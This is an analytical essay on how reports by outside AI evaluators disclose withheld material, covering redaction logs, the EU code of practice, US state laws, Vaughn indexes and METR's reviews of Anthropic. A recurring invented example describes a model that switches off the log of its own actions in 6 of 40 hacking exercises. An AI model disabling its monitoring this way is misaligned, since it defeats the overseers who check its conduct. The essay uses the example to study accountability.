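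The European Union has the closest thing to a compulsory list of risk domains. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's Safety and Security chapter applies to the most capable models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

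A developer that signs the chapter must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other large-scale risks. It submits the results to the EU's AI Office in a model report. The report must include all evaluation results that matter for understanding the risks, how the developer ran and scored each test, and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The developer must also supply its outside evaluators' reports, as far as confidentiality obligations allow.

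The code has an equivalent of the "not tested" entry, which requires a developer that used no outside evaluator to justify this. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on a personal wiki, lists two acceptable grounds: the model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or the developer could not appoint a suitably qualified evaluator. The second ground requires an early search, and the code's example is a public call open for 20 business days. This is a sensible answer to Dye's problem, because outsiders can check whether a company advertised for evaluators more easily than they can check its claim that none were available.

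The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks, the developer publishes a "summarised version" of the report, and may remove material that would weaken its safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. A summary can merge four completed rows into a paragraph, so readers may not get a list to check even though the template requires a full account to the regulator. Outsiders also cannot grade the full reports as Reed and colleagues graded the public ones.

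### AEF-1 and the terms of a test

Evaluators have written their own template, the AEF-1 standard and checklist. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of testing organisations that the nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, SecureBio and RAND among the Forum's founding members. Transluce's *Governance* page dates AEF-1 to December 4, 2025. The European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

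AEF-1 covers the conditions of a particular evaluation, which *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises as sufficient access to the model, enough computing power and time, and the evaluator's freedom to decide on scope, methods and "the presentation of results". If a developer insisted that a result be left out because it looked bad, the evaluator could hardly claim to have controlled the presentation. It is less clear whether the evaluator could claim this when the developer requests a cut for confidentiality, which is the reason developers usually give.

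In its September 2026 open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, the AI Evaluator Forum asked evaluators placed inside companies for "transparency about their methods and findings, the nature of their access" and the wider terms of their work. It also called on companies to let evaluators share how their conclusions differed from those of other evaluators and the company's own staff. A template row for disagreements could expose some softening, because a milder conclusion would appear next to someone else's harsher one.

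A completed AEF-1 checklist can show readers who did the work and on what terms, but knowing the terms of a cyber test doesn't tell them whether the evaluator tested for biological risks at all. The closest thing to "tested, result withheld" entries in a recent report is a table in METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. METR also chose the table's rows after seeing the evidence, so if it had left one out, readers would not have seen a gap, as they would have if someone else had fixed the list in advance.

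### How a completed template can still mislead

An entry for a broad domain can be true but nearly useless. "Cyberattacks" could include finding flaws in software, exploiting them, moving through a company's network and avoiding detection. An evaluator who tested only the first can honestly write "tested, result stated". Readers don't know which parts were left out, so the cover Dye described still exists within a single row. The Canadian government's guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, asks evaluators to state which risks they are testing for and in what setting. This helps because a test of how ordinary people use a model may be weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could do with it. Narrower rows would help too, but replacing "Biology: withheld" with "making a virus spread more easily: withheld", for example, could show an attacker where to look.

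Another danger is boilerplate, such as a row that reads "we conducted extensive testing and found no significant concerns". McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by making their questions concrete. They rejected "Does it describe how the test was developed?" in favour of questions such as whether anyone had independently reviewed the answer key. Authors can also bury an answer in detail. In a later experiment, *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin required participants to report truthfully but let them choose how complicated to make the report. Participants chose complicated reports more than half the time, and they benefited because readers made systematic mistakes.

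Precise questions are harder to dodge, but they miss relevant facts just outside their wording. The AEF-1 checklist includes a question about whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that METR could answer "No" even though one of the people behind its November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job. That answer was accurate, and METR didn't conceal the talks, since the link Bak-Coleman gives for them leads to METR's own disclosures. But someone who read only the checklist would have missed them. The question also leaves out staff who recently left one of these companies, whereas the journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant for 48 months. Adding a time limit would fix this gap fairly easily, though people will presumably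 find other gaps.

Some findings fall outside the domains a template lists. Automated AI research, the subject of METR's dispute with Anthropic over the factor of two, is not one of the EU's four named risks, although the duty to look for other risks may cover it. A final row for "anything else" would help because an evaluator would then have to write something false to hide an unexpected finding, though an outsider would find it very hard to show that "nothing further" was untrue. Reports can also omit companies. In METR's spring pilot, a company could withdraw silently. Publishing a list of participating companies before the work began would have revealed a withdrawal, which a list of domains would not.

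Templates are least effective against softened results, because a softened result still fills its row in the template. Anthropic's August statement that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2" would have counted as "tested, result stated". Reed and colleagues found two cases in which a reported score gave readers a milder picture than a fuller account would have, with no sign that anyone intended it. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

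The other case concerns a virology test from SecureBio. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question and reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio later ran the harder version it recommends, in which the model has to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI could not have followed it. OpenAI had also disclosed which format it used. But a reader without specialist knowledge would have had no reason to suspect that the easier format might hide a difference between the models.

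Two requirements in these templates target this kind of problem. For full marks under STREAM, a report must state which scores would indicate a dangerous ability and whether the authors chose those scores before or after the test. A separate criterion covers what evidence would prove the overall conclusion wrong. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues graded gave concrete conditions that would disprove its conclusion.

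The EU's random samples are the other safeguard, and they don't depend on how the author words a conclusion. In the earlier example, a model switches off its activity log in 6 of 40 hacking exercises. Five transcripts drawn at random would include at least one of those six about 58% of the time, and ten would about 85% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more than five, but something would have to prompt it to ask, and the public doesn't automatically see any of the transcripts.

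## Redaction logs and redaction statements

A template row marked "tested, result withheld" covers a whole risk domain, but most redactions are smaller, often a paragraph or a column of figures. A *redaction log* lists every removal, with its location, general subject, reason and who requested it. A *redaction statement* is a much shorter declaration of whether anything was removed and whether the removals mattered to the conclusions. AI evaluators have mostly published statements, though METR came closer to a log in November 2026.

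### What goes into an entry

If a redaction log gives the location of each cut, readers can see which claim has lost its support. A page missing from the methods section may only stop others from repeating a test, while two sentences missing just before a conclusion could have been the main evidence against it. Listing locations works best if the evaluator also leaves a visible gap at each one, because readers can then check that the gaps match the log entries. If the evaluator closes up the text, readers have to rely on the log alone.

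Recording the length of each redaction in the log lets readers tell a deleted product name from a deleted chapter, but an exact length can reveal the deleted text. In 2004 the cryptographers David Naccache and Claire Whelan studied a declassified US intelligence briefing in which officials had blacked out a word. They measured the gap, worked out the font and searched a dictionary for words that would fit and could follow "an". They settled on "Egyptian". A log can avoid this problem by giving rounded lengths, such as "about a paragraph".

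The general subject of the missing text is the hardest part to write. "Technical details" could describe almost anything, but "a flaw in the login page of a named product" shows an attacker where to look. A reasonable minimum is a description that lets readers identify which of the report's conclusions the missing text concerns.

The reason given for a redaction should name a particular harm. Many readers would accept a redaction that keeps a working attack from criminals, but fewer would accept one that protects a company's lead over its rivals. The log entry should also record who asked for the redaction, since an evaluator removing its own attack instructions differs from a developer removing criticism of itself. If the evaluator objected, the entry should record that too.

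The last part is *materiality*, whether the withheld item would change a reader's view of the report's conclusions. Only someone who has seen the item can judge this, so readers depend on the evaluator's honesty more here than anywhere else in the log. Fixed grades help a little, so the sample below uses METR's "minor" and "significant".

The sample again uses the invented evaluation with 40 hacking exercises. In this sample, the evaluator concluded that the developer would probably notice if someone misused the model.

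| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Place** | Section 2, after the second paragraph | Section 3, last column of the results table | Section 5, just before the conclusion |
| **Length** | About a page | 40 figures | Three sentences |
| **General subject** | How the model exploited an unrepaired flaw in common office software | Computing cost of each exercise | The model's treatment of the log of its own actions |
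| **Reason** | Public safety: attackers could copy the steps | Trade secret: rivals could work out the model's running costs | Security: the passage describes how the developer monitors the model |
| **Requested by** | Evaluator | Developer | Developer; the evaluator objected |
| **Effect on conclusions** | None: the report still says that the attack worked | Minor: readers can't tell what such an attack would cost | Significant: the passage casts doubt on the claim that the developer would notice misuse |

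Entry 3 is the one that would worry a careful reader. It doesn't disclose that the model switched off the log in 6 of the 40 exercises, so the reader might imagine something milder or much worse. But the reader does learn from it that the evidence for the conclusion is weaker than the published text suggests, and that the evaluator wanted to say so. A redaction statement could have conveyed only that the developer had made cuts, at least one of them important.

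### The index in Vaughn v. Rosen

American courts have used something like this log for half a century. The Freedom of Information Act gives people a right to see federal records unless an exemption applies, such as those for classified material and trade secrets. Robert Vaughn, a law professor, asked the US Civil Service Commission for its evaluations of how well federal agencies managed their staff. The Commission refused, and one of its officials stated under oath that several exemptions covered the evaluations. The trial judge accepted the statement.

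In 1973, in Vaughn v. Rosen, the federal appeals court in Washington sent the case back. Its main concern was that only the government knew what was in the documents. Vaughn couldn't argue that a page fell outside an exemption without knowing what was on it, and a judge reading a large pile of records alone would have no opponent to help spot weak claims. The court therefore required agencies to justify their refusals in detail, separate the parts of a document they wanted to withhold from the rest, and provide an index matching each part to the exemption claimed for it. Lawyers now call this a Vaughn index.

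The agency has the burden of proof, so the judge presumes that a record should be released. For each entry, the judge asks whether the material described fits the exemption claimed. Since a 2016 amendment, the agency must usually also foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. The judge then asks whether the agency could release part of the passage, because the law requires it to release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. The requester can challenge each entry. If an entry is too vague to test, the judge can order a better one, read the document in private or order the agency to release it.

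A judge would probably not uphold the whole redaction in entry 3 of the invented log. The reason given is that the passage describes how the developer monitors its model, and the judge would ask whether that is true of all three sentences. If one of them says only that the model switched off its log in 6 of 40 exercises, the reason doesn't cover it, and the developer would have to release that sentence.

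Being specific also hurt the Commission's case. In 1975 the same court held that the exemptions the Commission mainly relied on did not cover its evaluations. Not every requester does as well, because judges generally presume that agencies describe their records in good faith, and they defer to agencies especially on national security. An agency will often win if its index is reasonably detailed and nothing contradicts it.

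Sometimes even an index entry would reveal too much. In the 1970s a journalist, Harriet Phillippi, asked the CIA for records of its efforts to stop news stories about the Glomar Explorer, a ship the agency had used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The CIA would not confirm or deny that it had such records. In 1976 the appeals court accepted that an agency might need to answer this way, but required the CIA to explain why in public, in as much detail as it could. The Act has a similar exception for ordinary redactions. An agency must mark how much it deleted and under which exemption, unless the marking itself would harm an interest that the exemption protects.

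### Character and justification in three state laws

The AI laws of three US states include a much more limited version of the log. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027.

According to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), California allows redactions only where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. The developer must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in any published version, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", and must keep the unredacted information for five years. New York's act allows redactions on the same grounds and imposes the same duty to describe their "character and justification",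 according to the law firm Davis Polk.

In both states the duty applies to documents that developers publish about themselves, including the framework in which a large developer explains how it manages catastrophic risks and the transparency report that must accompany a new model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that a system card can serve as the transparency report if it contains the required items. If METR publishes its own report on a model and the developer cuts a paragraph from it, neither law requires anyone to describe the cut.

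Large developers in New York must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the transparency report, including the part outsiders played in them. But a developer whose summary reduces ten outside findings to seven hasn't blacked anything out, so it could argue that it has made no redaction and has nothing to describe.

Illinois's law goes further than California's because it covers an outside auditor's report. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check its compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks. The developer may redact the auditor's report on much the same grounds as in California, and must send the redacted version to state officials and publish a copy. As DLA Piper quotes the law, the published copy must describe the character and justification of the redactions, with the same exception as in California, "to the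 extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction." The audited company therefore both makes the redactions and describes them. An earlier version of California's bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required audits from 2030 and had the auditor, not the developer, send the state a summary that fairly presented the outcome. Legislators dropped the audits before the bill passed.

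"Character" roughly corresponds to the general subject in a log entry, and "justification" to the reason. The quoted wording doesn't require a developer to say where a cut is, how long it is or how it affects the conclusions. A developer could perhaps comply by writing "technical information, removed to protect trade secrets" once at the top of a document, no matter how many cuts it had made.

The exception is sensible, for the same reason that the CIA sometimes needs to refuse to confirm or deny. But the developer makes the initial decision about when it applies, and nobody has the right Vaughn had to contest each entry before a judge. California leaves enforcement to its attorney general. The state also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though Kilpatrick Townsend notes that reasonable statements made in good faith are not violations. The ban might apply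 to a developer that lied about what it had cut, but it is unlikely to apply to one that was only vague.

### From a forum reply to a table

Evaluators' own reports fall outside most of these rules, so what readers learn about cuts depends on contracts and habit. In August 2025 METR published a report on OpenAI's GPT-5 with a note on its independence. METR said there that the redactions had not affected its conclusions or tone, but it listed them only when someone asked on the forum LessWrong. Sato, a METR staff member, replied that METR had redacted three things:

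- details and specific language from the "assurance checklist", a set of facts about the model that METR had asked OpenAI to confirm
- some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on August 1

Sato repeated that none of this had changed METR's conclusions or tone, and thought it reasonable for OpenAI to review a public report that nobody intended as formal oversight. The list gives only general subjects, without lengths or a separate reason for each item, but it is more useful to readers than the assurance alone. The checklist concerned what OpenAI had told METR about its own model, so someone who doubted those answers now knew that part of the exchange was missing. The third item refers to an earlier document that a person with access could compare with the final report. The reply was three short lines and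 doesn't seem to have revealed anything sensitive, so METR could presumably have included the list in the original report.

By the following spring, METR had put the general statement at the top of its Frontier Risk Report, under the label "redaction summary statement". Readers no longer had to search the footnotes for it, but the report still gave them no list of redactions.

The November assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic left out so much that it needed a redaction statement longer than one sentence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares to the public, invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that METR's team, equal to about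 two and a half full-time people, held some fifteen interviews over eleven weeks. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was removed.

Anthropic used its right to redact most of METR's best evidence, and METR's table shows the kinds of evidence missing. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

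Redaction logs and statements let readers match conclusions to missing evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted METR as finding no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, and noted directly below that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A reader who knows about the redaction can still accept the conclusion, but has to take METR's word for it.

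The table is less helpful for judging whether the redacted evidence supported a higher or lower estimate. Mowshowitz thought METR was implying that the full case for rapid acceleration was stronger than the part it could publish. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The direction matters because the published figures differ. The estimate of 1.9 from benchmark scores covered Anthropic's own models, and Bot Mutiny reports that the figure was only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than others do. A reader with only these numbers might have settled on something below "about twice as fast", and can't tell how much the redacted evidence raised METR's estimate. A log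 could briefly note the direction, such as "supports a higher estimate", although in some cases that would reveal the result itself.

Anthropic gave one reason for all its redactions. METR quotes the company as saying they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 to ask about the basis for the redactions. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland replied a week later in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), arguing, as co-founder Sam McCandlish had, that the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers. White declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information, and called the loss of verifiability a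 trade-off that the company continued to assess.

This defence combines an ordinary commercial interest in protecting a company's lead with a separate safety argument for slowing the spread of techniques that speed up AI research. The safety argument is fairly serious if the assessment is right about the pace. Some of the withheld evidence may qualify on both counts, but a forecast of a future model's scores might be valuable to investors and rivals without teaching anyone how to train a model faster. A Vaughn index would require Anthropic to state which claim applied to each item, but the contract did not. It let Anthropic redact anything non-public, whatever reason the company gave. Anyone who wants logs to restrain developers would first have to negotiate a closed list of permitted reasons, like the ones in the state laws.

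METR found some redactions hard to describe safely. This is a particular problem for research methods, where an entry such as "evidence that technique X halves the cost of training" would give a rival most of what it needed. METR acknowledged the difficulty and assured readers that the table or the text described, in some form, every redaction important to its conclusions. The redaction summary in METR's companion review of Anthropic's August risk report has no such table and states only that the review describes all the important redactions where they arise. That seems adequate for a shorter document, though a reader who wants to count the redactions has to go through the whole text.

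### What a log proves

An entry in a redaction log is good evidence that a cut took place, since neither the evaluator nor the developer gains anything by inventing one. It is weaker evidence that the cut was harmless, because an evaluator that depends on the developer for future access has some incentive to call a significant cut "minor". Readers also can't tell from the log alone whether it is complete. But a log does make it riskier to hide a removal. An evaluator that publishes a list of "every removal" and leaves one out has made a false statement, and anyone who later compares the original with the published text can prove it.

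A redaction log covers only what someone removed from a draft, so it misses findings that never made it into one. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities partway through the November assessment. METR had not reached any conclusion, so there was no finding to redact. Readers know about the check because METR mentioned it in its account of the process. Brinsa adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests for information, and a refusal also removes no text from a draft.

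A redaction log can also be empty when a developer's report leaves out most of its evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had no specific redactions to assess, but it lists evidence that Anthropic's report only summarised: internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave out the rest of this evidence. Freedom of information law has a similar problem. A Vaughn index lists only the records that an agency found, so a requester who suspects that others exist has to challenge the search separately.

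A redaction log also misses wording that changed before the log began. The October 2025 review in which METR's significant issues fell from six to three passed through Anthropic's confidentiality check unchanged, so a log of that check would have had no entries. An evaluator could start the log when it first shows the developer a draft, and record wording changes as well as removals. An entry might read "Section 5: 'serious' became 'notable' after a call with the developer; no new evidence". This would reveal a lot of softening, but it would also make the log long and tedious, because most edits are probably corrections that readers wouldn't care about.

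An earlier start also gives a developer a reason to make its case before a draft exists. If the developer succeeded in the invented evaluation, the published log would have two entries, both accurate.

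## Advance commitments to disclose that something was withheld

An advance commitment is an evaluator's promise, made before testing begins, to say publicly whether it withheld anything, whatever the results. Without this promise, a redaction log or statement exists only if somebody decides to publish one. If the evaluator decides after testing, both it and the developer already know whether the results are alarming.

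### Why the promise has to come first

Suppose the evaluator in the hypothetical hacking case has no rule about redaction statements and publishes one only when it thinks readers need it. Its last nine reports had none, although developers cut a few trade secrets from most of them. The tenth, about the model that switched off its activity log, opens with a statement that the evaluator has removed material important to its conclusions. Regular readers will correctly guess that the evaluator found something bad.

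The developer will anticipate the notice and object that the notice itself reveals confidential information. Because the objection is reasonable, it is hard to resist, especially for an evaluator that hopes to test the next model too. The evaluator may well agree to drop the notice.

If all ten reports had carried a redaction statement, the tenth would have stood out much less. The evaluator could also have told the developer that it always publishes a statement and that people would notice an exception. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how visibly giving up the power to concede often strengthens a negotiator's position.

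An early promise is also easier to get, because before testing a developer doesn't know whether the clause will hurt it. If it expects decent results, the clause makes a clean report more believable with little risk. After a bad result, the developer has only reasons to refuse.

### One risk report, two sets of terms

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report under different terms. Anthropic could veto the whole review of the misalignment section, which METR published on October 20, or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues said they had taken on the work before Anthropic announced new arrangements for evaluators, and that they expected different terms in future.

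By then, METR had published a policy, "Our approach to risk assessment" (October 14), which it cited on November 5 in its review of the section on automated research. This time Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to tell readers about any redactions.

Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review. That is reassuring about this review, but such statements are less useful as a general record when the developer can veto publication. If a developer blocked the worst two of ten reviews, the eight published ones could all truthfully state that nothing had been removed. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has blocked a METR review. The October review relied only on the company's internal risk report, while the November work drew on a great deal of other non-public data, so there was more to redact. The lack of cuts in October therefore doesn't show that Anthropic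 was more relaxed then.

Under the November terms, METR can tell readers that Anthropic redacted nothing, that it redacted something on which no finding significantly depended, or that at least one finding did depend on redacted material. This is much more informative than "some material removed". But METR has a right to disclose this, not a duty. If it used the right in some reports and not in others, readers couldn't tell what a missing statement meant. METR has mostly dealt with this by routinely including a statement, which appears at the top of its May report and of all three documents it published about Anthropic in October and November.

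The public promise came after the November work had begun. METR's broader assessment of Anthropic's research took eleven weeks, so the team must have started by about August 20, some eight weeks before the date on the policy. The contract may have included the same terms from the start, but outsiders can't check this. An evaluator that wants full credit for committing in advance should publish its terms before it starts work.

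### Anthropic's side of the bargain

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published the day after METR's policy, announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it couldn't make everything public because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. Anthropic also said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

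A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), says Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company can still require METR to redact "certain sensitive findings". That sounds narrower than the phrase METR used in November, "any non-public information", which covers nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company. Anthropic seems to have given up the power to block a report but can still remove most of its contents.

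The difference still matters because, despite the heavy redactions in November, METR could publish its main conclusions and tell readers about the cuts. With a veto, Anthropic could have blocked both.

A week after the announcement, the law professor Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asked whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. The disclosure terms give some reason to doubt it. Anthropic granted them voluntarily and could offer worse ones next time. METR didn't need approval for the text of its May report, but that freedom did not carry over to its June test of an OpenAI model. The terms also let METR report a redaction but not overturn one. However, both sides have described the arrangement in public, which makes it harder to abandon quietly, because people will ask why if METR's next report on Anthropic has no redaction summary or never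 appears.

### Four ways to keep a result quiet

A promise about redactions covers only one of the ways the developer in the hacking case could keep the six runs from the public.

| What the developer could do | Clause that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Keep quiet about the fact that anyone tested the model | A public notice that the engagement has begun |
| End the engagement before there is a report | A public notice whenever either side ends the work early |
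| Cut the passage about the log | A statement in every report on whether anything was withheld and whether the conclusions depend on it |
| Block the report or delay it indefinitely | A date by which the evaluator will publish the report or a reason for not publishing it |

The opening notice is the hardest clause to reconcile with confidentiality. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) puts the timing of evaluations of unreleased models, and even the developer's name, in its most restricted category. This makes sense because rivals who learn that an evaluation has started could infer that a new model is close.

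An evaluator could avoid most of the problem with a standing notice, published once a year, that lists the companies it works with but gives no dates or model names. Anthropic's October announcement is somewhat similar. It names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators alongside METR, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Outsiders can therefore ask what became of each evaluator's work without knowing which models are involved.

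Another option is to record the start of an evaluation privately and publish the record later. The US clinical trials register does this for new medical devices. The company registers a trial around the time it begins, but the register normally hides the entry until the FDA has approved or cleared the device. An evaluator could similarly publish its notice when the developer releases the model. Some models are never released, so the clause would also need a deadline, perhaps six months after the evaluation starts.

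Financial auditing has a tested rule for engagements that end early. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that corporate financial statements get more rigorous outside scrutiny than AI does, partly because the law makes it hard to drop an auditor quietly. An American listed company whose auditor resigns or is dismissed must file a public notice within four business days. The notice must describe any significant disagreements over accounting in roughly the previous two years. The company must also request and file a letter in which the former auditor states whether it agrees with the notice's account.

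The letter stops the company from blaming a scheduling problem when the real cause was a disagreement. METR's spring pilot, with its silent exit, had nothing similar. An AI evaluation contract could let each side publish a sentence or two on why the work ended. Both sides would have to do this even when the reason was harmless, such as the evaluator's lead researcher changing jobs. Otherwise, every exit notice would look like an accusation.

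The notice could give the reason for not publishing a report from a short fixed list, such as public safety, trade secrets, security or unfinished work. "Unfinished" is the easiest reason to misuse, because an evaluator can always run one more test, so the notice should also state whether the evaluator had already reached any findings. It could also set a deadline for releasing the report. Most importantly, the evaluator must be able to issue the notice without the developer's approval, or the developer could block the notice along with the report.

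### What a notice gives away

Developers can fairly object to all four clauses that a notice can itself spread dangerous information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified such dangers in his 2011 paper *Information Hazards*, partly by how the information is conveyed. The table below uses examples from AI evaluation that are not Bostrom's, and the last column shows whether the bare sentence "we withheld something" could do the same harm.

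| Type of hazard | How it works | Example from an AI evaluation | Could a bare notice do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Specific details enable harm | The laboratory steps for making a pathogen | No |
| Idea | A general idea is enough, without the details | The news that a certain kind of request defeats a model's safeguards | No, unless the notice describes the subject |
| Attention | Emphasis leads people to something they could already have found | A warning that an old hacking trick works well on a new model | Yes, a little |
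| Template | An example gives people a pattern to copy | A full transcript of a successful attack | No |
| Signalling | A person's behaviour reveals something hidden | An evaluator that is usually prompt suddenly delays a report | Yes |
| Evocation | A vivid presentation provokes a harmful state of mind | A frightening transcript that causes panic | Hardly |

Attention hazards can be serious. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a leader of an Egyptian jihadist group allied with al-Qaeda, wrote that his side had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only when its enemies repeatedly expressed concern that they were simple to make. Bostrom also warned that an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. If a model is already on sale, an attacker who reads that an evaluator withheld something about biology knows which questions to try on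 it.

Bostrom also classified information hazards by the harm they do. Information can strengthen an enemy or reveal a company's intellectual property to a rival, and developers rely on both arguments when they ask for redactions. His list includes embarrassment hazards, in which true facts damage someone's reputation. A contract that let a developer redact any "information hazard" in Bostrom's sense would therefore let it redact whatever made it look bad, so the contract needs to name the hazards that justify redaction.

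### From 10% to 99%, or to 12%

Bayes' rule shows how much a notice reveals. A reader's odds that a claim is true after seeing the notice equal their odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the notice if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose the model has a dangerous ability in 100 of 1,000 evaluations, so a reader who knows nothing else should put the chance of danger at 10%. One evaluator issues notices only for results it considers dangerous, which it does in 95 of the 100 dangerous cases and, by mistake, in 1 of the 900 harmless ones. Another issues a notice whenever it withholds anything, including trade secrets. It also issues notices in 95 of the dangerous cases, but it issues them in 720 of the harmless ones too, because developers have routine secrets to protect in those cases.

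| | Notices in 100 dangerous cases | Notices in 900 harmless cases | Chance of danger if there is a notice | Chance of danger if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices for dangerous results only | 95 | 1 | 99% | 0.6% |
| Notices for routine secrets too | 95 | 720 | 12% | 3% |

The first evaluator is 855 times as likely to issue a notice when the model is dangerous as when it is not (95% against about 0.11%), so a notice moves the odds from 9 to 1 against danger to 95 to 1 in favour of it. The second is only about 1.2 times as likely (95% against 80%), so its notice barely changes the reader's view. An attacker can also infer from the first evaluator's silence that a model is not worth pursuing.

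This can work even if routine secrets are somewhat less common. If an evaluator wants readers who see a notice to put the chance of a harmful case at no more than 20%, it needs to issue notices in about 380 of the 900 harmless cases, or 42%. Some cuts are routine, such as those Sato listed for METR's GPT-5 report. An evaluator with too few routine cuts might be tempted to invent some as cover, but those notices would be false, and readers would have no reason to believe the rest.

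METR's second disclosure, on whether findings depended significantly on redacted material, reveals more. Suppose the second evaluator adds this disclosure to its notices and reports significant dependence in 60 of the 95 dangerous cases and 72 of the 720 harmless ones. A reader should then put the chance of danger at about 45% if a notice reports significant dependence, and lower it to about 5% if it doesn't.

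This extra information is what honest readers most want, but attackers can read it too. The risk depends on the subject. A hint that METR's view of Anthropic's research speed rests on hidden evidence would hardly help a criminal. A similar hint about biological weapons could help one, so an evaluator might say in that case only that the report as a whole has significant redactions, without tying them to a domain. Readers would then know that some conclusion had lost its published support, but not which one.

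### Answers that reveal less

Governments have several ways to hide a signal of this kind. In Phillippi v. CIA, the court considered the CIA's refusal to confirm or deny that it had records about the Glomar Explorer. Such a refusal hides whether records exist only if the agency also gives it when it has none. An evaluator would need to be equally consistent. If it told journalists that it had withheld nothing about chemistry or cyberattacks, but refused to confirm or deny withholding anything about biology, they would conclude that it had withheld something about biology.

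Such an answer also becomes less effective once the secret is public. In 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the CIA's refusal to confirm or deny that it had records on drone strikes, because the president and other officials had already discussed the strikes publicly. An evaluator that used this answer for a whole report would defeat the purpose of the commitment, since readers wouldn't know whether anything was missing. The answer is better suited to follow-up questions about the subject of a cut the report has already disclosed.

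Another method is to report counts in ranges. The FBI can use national security letters to demand customer records from companies, usually with an order not to tell anyone. Under a 2015 law, companies may publish how many such demands they receive, but only in ranges. These can be 1,000 wide, starting at 0–999, or narrower if the company combines several kinds of demand. Because the lowest range includes zero, a company that received no letters looks the same as one that received several hundred. Twitter sued for the right to publish exact numbers and lost on appeal in 2023.

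A range that includes zero would be a poor choice for AI evaluators. METR has published so few model evaluations that readers would learn almost nothing from "0–9 reports withheld". Ranges are more useful for describing how much was cut from a single report. An evaluator could choose between "none", "1 to 4 passages", "5 to 19" and "20 or more". Because "none" is a separate option, readers would still learn whether anything was cut, but not the exact number of passages.

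A *warrant canary* is a regularly published statement that a company has received no secret government demands. The company removes the statement if it receives one, to try to reveal the demand without breaking a ban on disclosing it. Reddit included such a statement in its transparency report for 2014 but not in the one for 2015. When users asked about the omission, its chief executive said he had been advised not to say anything "one way or the other".

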